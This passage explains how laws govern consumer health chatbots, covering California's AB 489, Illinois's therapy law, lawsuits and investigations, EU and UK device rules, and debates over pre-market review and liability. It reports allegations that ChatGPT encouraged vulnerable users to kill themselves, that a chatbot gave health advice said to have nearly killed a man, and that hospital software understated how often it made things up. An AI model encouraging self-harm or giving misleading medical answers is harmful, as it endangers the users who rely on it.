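States can also address the problem through their power to license doctors. California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, bars companies that develop or deploy AI systems from using terms, letters or phrases that falsely imply a health care license, either in a system's advertising or in its functioning. It also bars wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use is a separate violation, and the state's professional licensing boards can enforce the law.

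AB 489 governs how a chatbot presents itself much more than whether it is accurate. A chatbot plainly labeled as AI can give a wrong diagnosis without breaking the law. Saying "I'm not a doctor, but you seem depressed" would probably be lawful too. A chatbot that introduces itself as "Dr. Lee, your cardiologist" probably breaks the law even if its diagnosis is correct. The law doesn't require a disclaimer, so chatbots don't violate it just by no longer giving one.

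This protection is still useful, because people may trust advice more if they think a doctor has checked it. But it would have made little difference for Caswell, Fowler and the man with bromide poisoning, because nothing on record suggests that they thought they were talking to a doctor.

Other states have focused on therapy. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law defines therapy to include services that diagnose a person's mental health, so it comes closer than California's AB 489 to covering what a chatbot writes. However, a single remark about depression in a reply about an email is hard to call a therapy service. Nevada bars AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide mental health care, and Utah requires mental health chatbots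 to disclose that they are AI. Like AB 489, both laws deal largely with how companies present a product.

### Lawsuits and investigations

Lawsuits don't need a regulator's approval, so the courts may face these questions before the FDA answers them. Some of the cases so far are about mental health or law rather than medical advice.

| Case or inquiry | Complaint | Step reached |
|---|---|---|
| Florida pastor against OpenAI | Health advice that he says nearly killed him | Filed by July 2026 |
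| Suits against OpenAI over suicides | ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable users to kill themselves | Filed November 2025 |
| Garcia against Character Technologies | A 14-year-old's suicide after using a companion chatbot | Judge let most claims proceed in May 2025; parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| Life insurer against OpenAI | ChatGPT practiced law without a license | Filed in 2026 |
| Texas attorney general | Marketing of chatbots as mental health tools | Investigation announced August 2025 |
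| Texas and Pieces Technologies | Misleading accuracy claims for hospital software | Settled September 2024 |

Law360 reported the Texas investigation and the suits over suicides, whose plaintiffs call ChatGPT a "suicide coach". OpenAI responded that it trains ChatGPT to calm such conversations and guide people to real-world support. The pastor's suit is the most relevant to medical advice, but a complaint contains only one side's account.

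The insurer's suit matters for medicine because of its legal theory. According to JUCM's *Chatbots Practicing Medicine Poorly*, the insurer alleges that ChatGPT advised someone to reopen a settled disability case and helped draft more than 40 legal filings. Alan Ayers, a senior editor at the journal, asks how long it will be before a similar case tests whether a chatbot can practice medicine without a license. The comparison is limited because a patient with a late diagnosis has to show that the chatbot caused the delay, while an insurer can point to the cost of answering the filings.

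The Pieces settlement is the only one of these actions directly about accuracy. Texas alleged that the company had understated how often its software, which summarizes patients' records for hospitals, made things up. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose more about its products' accuracy. Consumer protection law could apply here because the company had advertised an error rate. It is less clear how the law would apply to a chatbot that sounds 90% sure and is right 70% of the time if the company makes no such claim.

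Getting evidence is another obstacle for patients. DeVerna and colleagues write that a doctor leaves an entry in a medical chart, while exchanges with a chatbot normally leave no record outside the company and the user's account. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning never saw his conversation. A court can order a company to produce its logs, but only after the patient has linked the injury to the chatbot and found a lawyer.

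### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also treats software as a device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosis, prediction or treatment of disease, among other medical purposes. The regulation determines that purpose from the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. This is narrower than the American test, which also mentions a product's design. The regulation's preamble adds that general-purpose software is not a device, even when people use it in health care.

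The EU is stricter once software counts as a device. Under the regulation's Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions belongs at least in class IIa, the second-lowest of four main risk classes. It belongs in class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body has to assess products in class IIa or above before they are sold. The EU has no equivalent of the FDA's policy of leaving symptom checkers alone.

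Under the AI Act, an AI system that is a medical device and needs an independent assessment also counts as "high-risk", which brings duties on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. It originally set these duties to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

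A developer that disclaims any medical purpose for its general-purpose chatbot largely avoids these high-risk duties. It must still document the underlying model and make sure users know they are dealing with AI. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. None of these remaining duties requires anyone to check whether the chatbot's diagnoses are right.

The United Kingdom's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said in a 2023 statement that a large language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer offers it only for general purposes and makes no medical claims. The agency said a model probably is a medical device if its developer adapts it or directs it toward medical purposes, or claims it can be used for them. The agency's guidance on medical apps also rejects general disclaimers such as "this is not a medical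 device" if the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

On that reasoning, ChatGPT's ordinary version would probably remain outside British device law, but the status of a health feature that interprets lab results is much less clear. Being classed as a device would have milder consequences in Britain than in the EU, because Britain's rules still follow older European directives. Those directives put much medical software in the lowest class, where manufacturers mostly certify their own products.

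### Review before sale

Luis Gil Abinader told MedTech Dive that he wants greater oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. He is policy director of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions. His approach would base oversight on how people use chatbots, since a disclaimer doesn't make a wrong answer about someone's symptoms any safer. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers consumer chatbots one of the more dangerous health uses of generative AI. She particularly supports monitoring after products go on sale.

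The best argument for device-style review is that patients can't check the answers themselves. A regulator could require tests with real users and look for false alarms as well as missed emergencies. Such review would be difficult in practice because a chatbot can receive almost any message and changes often, so approval of one version may be weak evidence that the next is safe.

### Lighter rules that preserve access

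In its January 2026 proposals, OpenAI argues that the FDA's practice of evaluating devices one disease at a time could lead it to demand data on every potential disease, which OpenAI calls "neither feasible nor necessary for safe and effective use". The company asks the FDA to work with industry on a clear route to market for consumer AI devices, without asking for them to be exempt. It also asks the agency to clarify when AI that supports doctors is a device.

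Its case is based on access. Seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, and Americans who live more than a 30-minute drive from a hospital send nearly 600,000 health messages a week. If regulation removed or weakened the chatbot, many of these people would have no doctor to ask. But the figures measure demand, not whether the answers helped. Proposing rules for consumer AI devices is also somewhat at odds with maintaining that ChatGPT's own health product isn't meant to diagnose.

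The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by both how independently a product acts and the consequences of an error, but warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access, discourage investment and give foreign competitors an advantage. The Chamber also wants the FDA to keep the term "device" within the statutory definition, which would tend to exclude general chatbots.

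### Liability after harm

The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would let people sue AI developers in federal court under product liability rules. Durbin argues that the threat of lawsuits would force companies to design for safety. This approach doesn't require a regulator to predict every failure, and it doesn't restrict harmless products. Groups representing health care providers also want developers to be held responsible. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument to the FDA that developers are best equipped to evaluate these tools.

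The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

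Liability is less effective against some of the errors that matter most here. Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, and a patient who never received a warning may not know that the chatbot should have given one. A false alarm that causes a week of needless worry is rarely worth suing over, even if it happens to millions of people. Companies that fear lawsuits could also make their chatbots send more people to hospital unnecessarily.

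A reporting system would help under any of these approaches. DeVerna and colleagues propose giving users a legal right to their own health conversations with a chatbot, and having someone collect and investigate reports of harm, as already happens with drugs. They also want independent researchers to have access to the deployed systems, because a company that reports on itself decides what counts as harm. These records would give regulators an error rate and patients evidence for a claim. They could also show whether people far from a hospital are better off with a chatbot, as supporters of lighter rules currently assume.
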